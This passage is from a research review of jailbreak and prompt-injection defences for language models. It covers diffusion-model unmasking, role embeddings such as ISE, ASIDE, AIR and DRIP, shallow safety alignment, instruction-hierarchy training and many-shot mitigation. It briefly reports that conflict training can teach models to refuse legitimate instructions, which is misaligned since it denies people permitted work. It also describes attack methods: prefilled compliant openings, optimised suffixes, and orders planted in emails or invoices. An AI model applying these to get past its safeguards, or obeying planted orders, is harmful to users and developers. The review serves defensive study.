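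The gaps between diffusion models are larger still. *DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on a collection of disguised harmful requests. With no added defence, the requests succeeded 3% of the time on Dream, 24% on LLaDA and 73% on MMaDA. All three models write by unmasking, so most of the difference presumably comes from how their developers trained them.

Li and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of the generation process. They left each model's weights unchanged and varied only the rule for choosing which predictions to keep. Choosing at random instead of by confidence cut the success rate of the disguised requests from 24.0% to 20.7% on LLaDA and from 3.3% to 2.3% on Dream. These reductions are small, and on LLaDA, accuracy on school mathematics problems also fell from 75% to 64%. The experiment compares two unmasking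 rules rather than unmasking with left-to-right generation, but it suggests that generation order has a limited effect on ordinary jailbreaks.

### Tokens that the model can't take back

In the usual unmasking procedure, a diffusion model can revise its prediction for a position only while that position is masked. Once the software fixes a token, the token stays and influences every later prediction. When a half-finished answer shifts from agreement to refusal, presumably only the tentative predictions have changed. A left-to-right model can't revise what it has written either, but with a diffusion model, the first tokens to be fixed may be anywhere in the answer.

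In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They put a fixed sentence somewhere in the masked answer before the first pass and let the model fill in the rest. The sentence was an agreement to help for safety-trained models and a refusal for base models. The table shows how often the models then gave unsafe answers to harmful requests.

| Model | Inserted sentence | None | At the start | Halfway | Three-quarters through |
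|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, safety-trained | Agrees | 1.3% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 29.7% |
| Dream, safety-trained | Agrees | 1.9% | 74.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| LLaDA, base | Refuses | 86.3% | 7.7% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Dream, base | Refuses | 66.5% | 10.9% | 48.6% | 60.4% |

The opening of the answer still matters most, much as it does in a left-to-right model. But in LLaDA, a sentence three-quarters of the way through the answer could also change the text before it. That can't happen in a left-to-right model, which has already written the earlier text by then. Dream was much less sensitive to a late sentence, so this weakness varies between models.

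Wang and colleagues then examined LLaDA's answers without any inserted text. When LLaDA refuses, words of refusal usually appear as its leading predictions within the first 8% of passes. In 98% of its unsafe answers, a refusal word was also the top prediction for one of the first 16 positions at some point, but the software fixed such a word in place in only about 4% of them. The refusal signal lasted an average of 7 passes in unsafe answers, compared with 21 in safe ones. In these unsafe answers, the model had some tendency to refuse, but it faded before the software acted on it.

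Forcing a refusal word into the answer helped most in the earliest passes. On the base models, most of the benefit was gone after pass 8. Wang and colleagues call this "shallow-step alignment", by analogy with the finding that safety training in left-to-right models mainly affects the first few words. Safety in a diffusion model seems to depend heavily on both the first words and the first passes.

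This fits poorly with the idea that each pass makes the answer safer, and so does a measurement by Lee, Han and Kim (2026) in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*. They gave LLaDA harmful requests and compared its internal activations with a direction associated with harmful content. The harmful signal was weak in the early passes and grew stronger later. When an attack succeeded, 80% of the tokens that looked risky when they were fixed still looked risky 32 passes later. Even when an attack failed, 64% did. He and colleagues counted refusal phrases and Lee and colleagues measured activations, so the results don't contradict each other directly. But they make it hard to assume that these models' answers get steadily safer by default.

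### Spreading safety across the passes

If the early passes matter so much, a defence could change what happens in them or let the model reopen tokens later. Li and colleagues' method, DiffuGuard, does both without retraining. It adds randomness to the choice of which predicted tokens to keep, so that a harmful token isn't always kept when the model is confident in it. The randomness is greatest in the first pass and falls steadily to zero, which recovers much of the accuracy lost by adding it. After the model writes the first block of text, DiffuGuard also checks whether the prompt has distorted the model's internal state. If so, it masks part of the block again, bans the tokens that were there and has the model rewrite that part.

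DiffuGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 47.9% to 27.8% across four models and six types of attack. The paper's headline figure of 14.7% also required a safety reminder in the prompt. The check for distortion compares the full prompt with the harmful request inside it, so a defender would need a way to extract that request from the text that disguises it. This check and the rewriting that followed produced most of the improvement against attacks designed for diffusion models, and the randomness contributed little.

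Lee and colleagues propose a different combination. At each pass, their method estimates how risky the answer looks and shifts the model's activations towards refusal by a corresponding amount. A small classifier also checks the first block, and if it flags the block, the software masks it again and has the model rewrite it. The average success rate of three attacks fell from 41.4% to 22.7% on LLaDA, but only from 18.5% to 17.3% on Dream.

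They also retested DiffuGuard. It helped LLaDA, but on Dream the average attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 42.2%. In the original paper, DiffuGuard had lowered Dream's average from 34.9% to 7.6%. The two groups used different attacks and judges, and perhaps different settings, but the conflicting results mean that DiffuGuard can't be relied on yet.

The method from Wang and colleagues is simpler. When a refusal word has a high enough probability for three passes in a row, and is clearly more probable than words of agreement, the software immediately fixes it in place. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the requests' success rate fell from 28.8% to 23.3% on LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% on Dream, with almost no loss of accuracy on other tasks. The gains are modest, as one would expect from a method that can only preserve a refusal the model was already likely to give.

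Training can also cover more of the process. A2D, a method by Jeung and colleagues, hides random parts of harmful answers and trains the model to end the text wherever it meets such content, at any pass. It cut the success rate of one attack designed for diffusion models from over 80% to near zero. But *Re-Mask and Redirect* (Singh, 2026) found that interfering directly with half-written answers succeeded 89.9% of the time against LLaDA with this training and 76.1% against ordinary LLaDA. A comparable interference with the left-to-right Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 72.3% of the time. These attacks need access to the running computation, so they aren't in-context misalignment. The results suggest that A2D taught the model to handle the situations it was trained on, and that the ordinary diffusion model was about as easy to override as a left-to-right one.

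### New process, same safety training

These defences look more like patches than architectural fixes. They preserve or strengthen a tendency to refuse that comes from ordinary safety training, and in results so far a substantial share of attacks still work. Some of them do take advantage of a diffusion model's ability to rewrite any part of its answer in place. A model that could revise every token until the last pass might depend less on its own first choices. That would remove one class of failures, including those caused by openings it had not been trained to resist.

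Using a diffusion model wouldn't remove the influence of the prompt, where in-context misalignment begins. When the classifier by Lee and colleagues raises an alarm, their software masks 80% of the prompt and the first block of the answer. Without this step, an attack designed for diffusion models succeeded against LLaDA 82% of the time, compared with 63% for the full method. On Dream, masking the whole prompt instead of 60% of it cut the success rate from 78% to 27%, according to one of their two judges. Masking more of the harmful context made the defence much stronger, but a model can't learn a task from a prompt that has been erased.

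Override by example may be even harder to prevent by switching to diffusion models. The attacks in these experiments were mainly single, disguised harmful requests, so they don't show how a diffusion model responds as bad examples accumulate. If examples work by changing what the model infers about the kind of assistant in the text, the order in which the model writes words shouldn't matter much. A refusal in the middle of a long series of compliant replies would be just as out of place for a model that fills gaps. With enough examples, extra passes could make the answer fit the bad pattern more closely.

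## Can a transformer be built to know which text may give it orders?

Masking part of a hostile prompt protects a diffusion model by hiding the text that would mislead it. A less destructive approach lets the model read everything but marks each word with its source. Ordinary transformers tend to infer a text's role from its style more than from its tags. Since 2024, several research groups have modified the transformer to process the role as a separate signal.

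The software that assembles a prompt usually has a record of which parts came from the developer and which from a web page. In these designs, it passes that information to the network along with the tokens, as a mark that nobody can forge by typing. The mark could still have little effect on what the model does, so researchers have to measure that effect in experiments.

### An offset for every role

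Before its first layer, a transformer looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of several thousand numbers, called its embedding. The word "delete" gets the same embedding in a system prompt as in an email from a stranger. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a second list of numbers that depends only on the role:

input to the first layer = embedding of the token + offset for its role

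ISE, Wu and colleagues' version, has one offset each for system text, user text, data and the model's own output. Training adjusts them together with the other weights. The idea comes from BERT, an older language model that used similar offsets to tell two sentences apart.

They argue that tags are too sparse. Only a few tokens at each boundary mark the roles, and if a model is summarising a novel, the nearest boundary may be very far away. ISE marks every token of the novel with its role.

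Wu and colleagues tested this by training Llama 2 13B on ordinary instructions and then hiding orders in the data it had to process. With the order at the end of the data, ISE lowered the average attack success rate from 49% with special tags alone to 34%. With the order at both the beginning and the end, the rate fell from 49% to 39%. When the training data also included attacks, similar attacks succeeded only about 1% of the time with tags alone, so ISE had little room to improve on them. For attacks placed differently from those in training, ISE cut the success rate from 17% to 10%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ISE offers only limited robustness to adaptive attacks.

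### Rotating the data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, use a fixed rotation instead of a learned offset. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For each data token, the software splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and turns every pair through 90 degrees. The rotation matrix R for one pair has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), so

R·(x₁, x₂) = (−x₂, x₁)

A full embedding (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) becomes (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …).

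Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and "delete" was (3, 1). It would enter the network as (3, 1) in an instruction and as (−1, 3) in data. The two versions have the same length and are at right angles, because 3·(−1) + 1·3 = 0. If "remove" was (3, 2), its data version would be (−2, 3), which is as far from the data version of "delete" as the originals are from each other. The rotation therefore separates data from instructions but preserves the relations among data tokens, so the model can reuse much of what it learned about words in pretraining. A learned offset of, say, (0.1, 0.2) would only move "delete" to (3.1, 1.2), and a later layer might not distinguish that from a small difference in meaning.

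Giving data tokens a separate embedding table would also have worked in principle, but it would double the size of the table, and training it would take a lot of text with labelled roles. The rotation adds no parameters. When Zverev and colleagues tried smaller and larger angles on Qwen3 8B, the model separated instructions from data best at 90 degrees.

### How much did the rotation change?

The main experiment used six base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Zverev and colleagues trained three versions of each on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no attacks and no safety training. One version had the rotation, another had ISE, and the third had a standard architecture with special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining which part was data. The three versions of each model started from the same weights and were trained on the same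 examples, so the comparison is close to a controlled one.

Across 9,160 test cases, the researchers put an unrelated request either among the instructions or in the data. The separation score is the percentage of requests that a model ignores in the data, out of those it carries out when they are among the instructions. The rotation raised this score on every model, with the smallest gain on Llama 2 7B (12.3 points) and the largest on Mistral 7B (44.1 points). ISE gave no consistent gain. Performance on ordinary tasks changed little, but the rotated Mistral carried out fewer of the requests even when they were among the instructions, which makes its gain the hardest to interpret.

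The researchers then tried existing prompt injection benchmarks. BIPIA hides orders in material such as emails, web pages and code. StruQ adds them to the end of the data, except in its out-of-distribution set, where it adds them to both the beginning and the end. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the six models.

| Test | Standard architecture | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
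| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, end of the data | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out of distribution | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

On BIPIA's text tasks, all six rotated models did better than their standard versions, and for five of them the rate fell below 5%. The improvements in the last row are much less even. Qwen3 8B fell from 45.3% to 7.6% and Mistral from 24.3% to 10.8%, but the average for the other four models only fell from 50.2% to 49.4%. The standard version of Qwen3 also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points across three runs. How much the rotation helps depends on the model, and nobody has explained why.

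Zverev and colleagues also ran four tests of direct attacks, in which a user tries to make the model break its system instructions, for example by revealing a password. The rotation lowered the average success rate by about nine points on two tests, by less than three on a third, and not at all on the fourth.

ISE's poor result is surprising because both groups tested it on Llama 2 13B with similar training data and nearly the same StruQ attacks. Wu and colleagues found that ISE cut the out-of-distribution rate by ten points. Zverev and colleagues, who used different training settings and a newer set of reference answers, found rates of 54.6% without it and 54.9% with it. If such details can erase a ten-point benefit, ISE's advantage is fragile, and the rotation's might prove fragile too once other groups try it.

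### Does the model use the mark?

Zverev and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell instruction tokens from data tokens at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In the rotated model, classification was perfect from the first layer and stayed more accurate than in the other versions through the later layers. With ISE, it was also perfect at the first layer, but accuracy dropped in later layers to about the level of the standard model. ISE's offset may have done so little in these tests because the later layers had largely lost it.

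They also looked for an internal direction that marks text as an instruction. In the standard model, this signal was active on 39% of the tokens in orders planted in the data, compared with 15% in the rotated model. The comparison somewhat favors the rotated model, because the researchers fitted its direction on examples where the non-instructions were already rotated, so the direction may partly detect the rotation itself. Even with that advantage, rotation did not eliminate the signal.

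In the most informative experiment, the researchers took orders planted in the data and gave them unrotated embeddings, which mark text as instructions, without changing the rest of the prompt. The rotated model then carried out almost twice as many of them. This is good evidence that the rotation causes some of the resistance. But the model still obeyed orders correctly marked as data more than half as often as the same orders marked as instructions, so something else in the text, perhaps its style, must account for the remaining obedience.

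### A mark at every layer

If a mark fades as it passes through the network, a designer can add it again at each layer. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, do this with a method they call AIR. Every layer j has its own small table of learned vectors, one for each level of privilege. If token i has privilege k and arrives at layer j with the representation x, the layer works with

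x + s(j, k)

where s(j, k) is the vector for that layer and that privilege. For Llama 3.1 8B with three levels, this adds about 400,000 parameters, or 0.005% of the total. The highest level covers both the system prompt and the user's instruction. Data comes next, and the model's own response has the lowest level.

Kariyappa and Suh compare this to the history of position information in transformers. Early designs added a token's position once, at the input. Many newer ones apply it inside attention at every layer, which works better. Kariyappa and Suh expected that applying privilege information at every layer would work better too.

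They trained tags, ISE and AIR identically, on data that included some simple planted orders. Half of the models learned from correct answers alone, and the other half learned by preference training, which shows the model a good answer and a bad one and rewards it for favouring the good one. All the designs almost completely stopped a set of handwritten attacks. The researchers then used each model's gradients to search for a 100-token string that would make it obey a planted order to print a particular word. No such strings had appeared in training. The table shows how often this succeeded.

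| Model | Training | Tags | ISE | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Correct answers | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Correct answers | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct answers | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Preferences | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Preferences | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Preferences | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

AIR did best in every row. Because the training was the same and AIR adds almost no capacity, the difference very probably comes from where the role signal enters the network. This is some of the clearest evidence that an architectural change can help against attacks the models weren't trained to resist. The size of the benefit varies a lot. Kariyappa and Suh report an improvement of 1.6 to 9.2 times over the next best design, but in the last row it is only about 1.4 times. They also report steady improvement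 from tags to ISE to AIR, but on the smallest model ISE did worse than tags under both kinds of training.

The gradient search ran for only 50 steps on the models trained on correct answers and 200 on the others, and it was still improving as the steps increased. An attacker who ran it for longer would presumably do better. AIR offers no formal guarantee, and its tests covered only single exchanges, not long conversations or agents using tools.

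A role signal can easily be too weak. Qwen's internal representations contain much larger numbers than Llama's, so role vectors of the standard starting size barely changed them, and AIR worked poorly. Kariyappa and Suh had to make the vectors five times larger at the start of training. They made the same change to ISE on Qwen, so the comparison remained fair.

### Editing the data and protecting the instruction

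Marking every data token in the same way treats "Tuesday" like "ignore", although only one of them is likely to appear in an attack. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DRIP*, let the change depend on the token. If e is the embedding of a data token, the network receives

e + (e·W + b)

where training sets the matrix W and the vector b. If W were zero, every data token would get the same offset b, as in ISE. With a suitable W, the edit can be large for words that sound like commands and small for the rest. The aim is to remove a phrase's force as an order but keep its meaning. If a user asks for a French translation of an email that contains an order, the right response is to translate the order, and a model trained to disregard anything suspicious might leave it out.

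To teach this distinction, Liu and colleagues built training examples in which the same task appears as a planted order in one prompt and as the real instruction in another. Preference training rewards the model for answering the real instruction in both cases, so the model can't succeed by learning that certain requests are always suspect.

DRIP also has a second part, which protects the original instruction. In a left-to-right model, the representation of the last instruction token depends only on the text up to that point. If the data comes afterwards, nothing in the data can change this representation. DRIP stores it and averages it with the model's usual output state before each new token:

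h′ = ½·h(output) + ½·h(instruction)

Suppose a planted order would normally raise the score of the attacker's word by 6 relative to the right word. After averaging, its effect is only about 3, and the stored instruction supplies the other half of the score. Training could offset this by making the model's output states larger, so averaging doesn't guarantee protection, but it does give the instruction a path to the output that the attacker can't write to. The protection depends on the instruction coming before any hostile document, because an instruction that came after one would already reflect the document's contents.

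On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, gradient attacks succeeded 98.1% of the time without a defence and 1.1% of the time with DRIP. On Mistral 7B, the rate fell from 100% to 3.4%. Ordinary performance stayed close to that of the undefended models. In a test with agents and tools, DRIP cut the Llama model's attack success rate from 64.2% to 0.5%, but SecAlign, a training method without DRIP's change to the network, cut it to zero. The architecture seems to matter most when the attacker can optimise against the model.

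Tests with parts of DRIP removed suggest that the protected path for the stored instruction provides much of the security, while DRIP's main idea, editing each data token separately, seems mainly to preserve usefulness. Without the stored instruction, gradient attacks succeeded 62.8% of the time, even though the model still edited each data token. With the stored instruction and a single offset for all data tokens, they never succeeded, and the separation score rose from 80.9% to 90.1%, but the score on a test of general usefulness fell from 83.9% to 76.7%. The training data was just as important. When the model was trained without examples whose planted tasks appeared elsewhere as real instructions, 69.9% of gradient attacks still succeeded against the full architecture.

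### A separate route to the system prompt

In long conversations, the developer's rules have to compete with everything that comes after them. If attention gave every token the same score, a system prompt of 200 tokens would receive 1% of the weight in a context of 20,000 tokens. Trained models don't spread attention so evenly, but the competition is real. Li (2026), in *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers*, adds extra blocks that attend only to the system prompt. Each position in the text sends a query as usual:

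Q = X·W_Q,  K = X(system)·W_K,  V = X(system)·W_V

The queries Q come from the whole text X, but the keys K and values V, which determine what attention can retrieve, come only from the system prompt. The attention weights add up to one over the system prompt alone, so a longer conversation doesn't dilute them. The block then adds the attention output to the model's ordinary representation.

Li froze the original model's weights and trained only the new blocks, on 50,000 general examples. Li tried ten arrangements of the blocks on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then chose one with five blocks near the end of the network and trained it in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Li compared this design with two others that were trained on the same examples and had nearly the same number of trainable parameters, about 1.3 billion. One used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, to adapt the whole network. The other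 was a control that put small ordinary networks in the same places as the new blocks.

| Version of the model | Many-shot success (lower is better) | InjecAgent success (lower is better) | SysBench (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 10.0% | 82.0% | 60.8% |
| LoRA | 73.6% | 84.8% | 45.8% |
| Parameter-matched control | 38.1% | 71.6% | 42.3% |
| Cross-attention to the system prompt | 25.0% | 81.9% | 58.6% |

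InjecAgent plants orders in tool outputs, and SysBench measures how well a model follows its system prompt over several turns. The many-shot column is especially useful because the main tests of ISE, ASIDE, AIR and DRIP provide little evidence about override by example.

Cross-attention did better than the control on many-shot attacks, but much worse than the model Li started with. All three kinds of training reduced the model's resistance, and cross-attention to the system prompt limited the loss. That helps someone who has to fine-tune a model anyway, but it isn't evidence that adding cross-attention makes a safe model safer. On InjecAgent, cross-attention left the unmodified model's rate unchanged, while the control lowered it by about ten points.

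A test with long inputs also fits poorly with the idea that dilution was the problem. Li put a formatting rule in the system prompt and filled the user's message with up to about 32,000 tokens of essays. A protected route to the system prompt should help most here. But the unmodified model followed the rule 41.4% of the time, compared with 33.9% for cross-attention and 31.8% for the control.

Even the advantage over the control could have other explanations. The control has no attention at all, so the comparison can't show whether reading the system prompt in particular mattered. A better control would use the same attention blocks but let them read the whole conversation. Li, who acknowledges that the control's computation differs, trained each version only once. On the smaller model, the two designs performed similarly on most tests. Li also warns that the route "is not a hard security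 boundary".

A proposal posted on a forum in 2024 would separate the text more thoroughly, with one encoder for trusted text and another for untrusted text. An encoder turns text into internal representations that another part of the network uses to write the answer. With separate encoders, a hostile web page couldn't affect how the developer's rules are encoded. But the part that writes the answer would need to use the output of both encoders, and it could still learn to follow an order that came through the untrusted one.

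### Who decides what is data?

All these designs need software that identifies each token's role before the model reads it. An email client can do this easily, because the user types the request in one place and the messages come from a server. But in a general chatbot, a user may paste an email into his message and ask for a reply. The whole message then arrives as user text, so an order hidden in the email is marked as an instruction. Zverev and colleagues leave to future research the problem of working out roles while the model runs. Li's software can find the system prompt by looking for the tags around it, in which case the separate route is only as trustworthy as the tags.

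The marks also do little against jailbreaks, because the user's text counts as instruction. AIR gives the system prompt and the user's request the same privilege, and DRIP treats both as trusted. ISE and Li's design distinguish the developer from the user, but the model can't tell from that distinction which of the user's requests it should refuse.

Even text correctly marked as data has to influence the model's answer. A database can store a customer's name without interpreting it, but a language model has to interpret an email to answer questions about it. If a sender writes that a meeting has moved to five o'clock, the model's answer about the meeting should change. A dishonest sender can therefore mislead the user with a false time, without giving the model any orders. A mark that stopped the email from influencing the answer would also stop the model from using it to answer the user's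 questions.

Sometimes the model should follow instructions in the data. A programmer may ask an agent to install a tool by following the steps in its documentation, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* allows someone with authority to delegate it to other text in this way. So the rule can't be to ignore every instruction in text marked as data. The model has to decide whether someone with the right to delegate authority has delegated it to this document for this purpose. That decision depends on what the text means, and an attacker can write text to try to influence it.

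Untrusted tokens still take part in ordinary attention, so in a left-to-right model every later token can absorb information from them, including the tokens the model writes itself. If an agent reads a hostile email and begins its reasoning by summarising the email's instructions, the summary is marked as the model's own output even though its content came from the email. AIR's repeated signal helps the network keep track of where a token sits in the prompt, but it doesn't record where the information in that token's representation came from. Blocking attention to the untrusted tokens would prevent this, but it would also stop the model from using the data they contain.

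### Attacks designed for the new architectures

AIR and DRIP both attacked their own models with full access to the weights, which is a harder test than a fixed list of prompts. ASIDE's main results come from existing benchmarks, whose attacks weren't designed to defeat its rotation, so they don't show how well the rotation would hold up against an attacker who knew about it.

Two other groups tested ISE with gradient-based attacks and got very different results. Kariyappa and Suh's attacks succeeded between 4% and 47% of the time against preference-trained models with ISE. Liu and colleagues report success rates of 98.6% on Llama and 66.8% on Mistral. But even without an attack, their ISE models scored only 16.4% and 1.6% on the general test, where the undefended models scored about 85%. The training had apparently failed, so their results are weak evidence about the design. Both groups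 were also presenting a competitor to ISE and may have put less effort into making ISE work.

The attacks on AIR and DRIP only tried to make the model print one fixed word. This is a convenient target because researchers can compute how close each attempt comes. Real attackers often want an agent to take several steps that look like part of its job. Against DRIP, for example, an attacker might avoid wording that conflicts with the stored instruction and look for a harmful way to carry that instruction out. If a user asks an agent to pay the invoices in his inbox, the attacker could send a false invoice, and paying it would fit the instruction.

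### Starting earlier

All the experiments with these designs added role marks to models that had already finished pretraining. Fine-tuning then has to overcome the network's reliance on style, sometimes with only about 50,000 examples. Wu and colleagues suggest including their offsets in pretraining as a next step. A model that had reliable role marks from the start would plausibly depend less on style.

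Training such a transformer is difficult because ordinary web text has no role labels. A developer could mark all of it as data, since no web page has the authority to instruct the model. But web pages contain many questions followed by answers and requests followed by compliance, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting what comes next. A model trained this way could learn that orders marked as data usually get carried out, which is the opposite of what the developer wants. Post-training would then have to undo that habit.

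One alternative is to write pretraining documents in which the same request is obeyed under one mark and translated, summarized or quoted under another. Liu and colleagues' data does something similar on a small scale, and DRIP's resistance to gradient attacks largely disappeared without that data. A fair test would be to pretrain two small models on the same text, adding marks from the start for one and only in post-training for the other, and then plant orders in a style that neither model had seen.

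## Can a different training regime do what architecture has not?

The redesigned transformers all needed training data that taught them to use their new parts, and training alone sometimes achieved nearly as much as the redesign. Kariyappa and Suh trained Llama 3.1 8B either on correct answers alone, as in the StruQ method, or with preference training, as in SecAlign. Preference training with ordinary role tags made the model nearly as resistant to optimised injections as role vectors at every layer did without preference training. A developer who keeps the standard transformer may therefore still gain a lot by changing how it is trained.

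### A few words deep

Ordinary safety training seems to mainly change the opening of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful requests. About 96% of the chat models' replies began with one of a few stock refusal phrases. When the researchers started the base models' replies with a short apology and refusal and let the models write the rest, harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had no safety training, but they had learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal.

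Safety training can therefore do well on ordinary tests by changing only the first few words. The probability of a harmful reply is a product:

P(harmful reply) = P(opening) · P(rest | opening)

Suppose training cuts the probability of a compliant opening to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest of the reply, given that opening, at 0.9. The whole reply then has a probability of 0.0009, which looks very safe. But if something in the context supplies the opening, the model completes the reply with a probability of 0.9.

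Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern. On harmful answers, the chat models' predictions differed from the base models' mostly in the first few tokens. Llama 2 7B Chat continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40. This weakness also helps explain why fine-tuning undoes safety so quickly. Six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

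The way developers collect training data makes this outcome likely. People don't naturally write answers that start to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what it would write after one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical reason. Once a refusal has begun, the model already predicts the rest of it well, so the later tokens contribute very little to the gradient.

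The model may still detect that a reply is harmful after starting to write it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and reads the model's internal state there. Harmful replies become easier to distinguish from harmless ones at that marker as they get longer, while the ordinary tokens of the reply give a much weaker signal. So the shallowness lies more in how training controls the output than in the model's ability to detect harm.

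Examples in the context can also reproduce much of the visible effect of post-training. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) gave the base version of Llama 2 7B a prompt containing a few example answers, then asked it 434 questions on contested topics. The examples raised its average helpfulness score, graded by GPT-4, from 2.21 to 4.00 out of 5, compared with 4.78 for the chat model. With better-chosen examples and hints about the content, base models gave answers as similar to an aligned model's as that model's answers were to each other.

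The hints revealed part of the answer, and the questions weren't harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't show that a prompt can reproduce refusals under attack. But it fits the idea that the assistant is one of many speakers a base model can already imitate, in which case changing the context might make the model imitate a different one.

### Practising recovery

Qi and colleagues tried to make the training deeper with examples that no one would naturally write. They paired each of 256 harmful requests with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse immediately. The rest of the time, the training text began with up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, then switched to the refusal. They also included ordinary requests with the model's own earlier answers to preserve its behaviour elsewhere.

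The table shows attack success rates before and after this training. The optimised suffix is a string that a search procedure finds and adds to the request. HEx-PHI and AdvBench are collections of harmful requests.

| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
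| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training also helped against attacks it didn't include, though the optimised suffix still worked nearly one time in five. The model became only slightly worse at ordinary requests, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The order of training examples can also matter. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares staged preference training with standard preference training. With staged training, the average over three models rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's measure of how strongly a model suppresses unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 of a reply. These models also better resisted supplied openings to their replies.

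### Training on conflicts of authority

A model that can recover from a bad opening still has to know whose instructions to follow. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models on an "instruction hierarchy", in which they follow a lower-ranked instruction only when it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also from OpenAI, define this precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that the i-th role would accept, starting from the highest rank. Then

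Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Suppose the system prompt requires valid JSON, a data format. If the user asks for three city names, the model can satisfy both instructions by listing them in JSON. If the user asks for plain prose with no JSON, no reply can satisfy both, so the model follows the system prompt.

Training on such conflicts can easily teach a shortcut. Wang and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 that a model may learn to refuse whatever looks like an attack, even when the instruction comes from someone entitled to give it. Guo and colleagues designed IH-Challenge, a set of reinforcement learning tasks, to discourage such shortcuts. The tasks are simple, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program checks each reply. Some tasks contain a request that looks forbidden but isn't, and the model fails if it refuses. When the researchers left these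 tasks out, robustness rose slightly, but helpfulness in safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

The attacks in IH-Challenge change during training. A second model, which has no safety training, writes a conflicting message, tries it on the model being trained, and revises it based on the result, up to a fixed number of attempts. As the model being trained improves, attacks have to get better to succeed.

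Guo and colleagues used the method on GPT-5-Mini. Its average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its robustness to an internal set of fixed prompt injections rose from 44% to 100%. Its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Scores in science and mathematics hardly changed, but the model's win rate in ordinary chat against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%.

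In a harder test, 127 paid participants could refine their attacks and earned a bounty for success. They succeeded on 36.2% of the tasks they tried against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they averaged 33 attempts per task on the original and 52 on the trained model. When a second copy of the trained model checked each reply for violations, the rate fell to 7.1%. Guo and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack the finished one, and the attacker's success rate kept rising throughout its training. IH-Challenge clearly made violations rarer, but people and models that kept trying could still cause them.

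Guo and colleagues suggest training attacker and defender together. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained through self-play and used to make its models more robust. It also notes that OpenAI's latest models score near the maximum on the commonly used robustness tests, so a high score no longer distinguishes one model from another.

Another approach uses almost no attacks in training. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two text-processing instructions and runs a small program for each to produce the reply it calls for. Preference training then favours the reply that obeys the higher-ranked instruction. Since each instruction is harmless on its own, the model should be less likely to learn what attacks look like instead of whose instructions to follow.

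### Flattening the many-shot curve

Training on authority conflicts doesn't directly address override by example, where the context may contain no instruction to override. Anthropic found that training against many-shot attacks hardly changed the exponent, the rate at which each added example makes a harmful reply more likely. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery report a more hopeful result with Llama 3.1 8B.

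The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks containing a long series of bad replies, either answers to harmful questions or insults, followed by a correct final reply. Half of these attacks used the model's real role tags and half used invented ones. Invented tags matter because an attacker can still use them when a company removes the real ones from a user's text. The remaining examples were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, which they included to preserve in-context learning.

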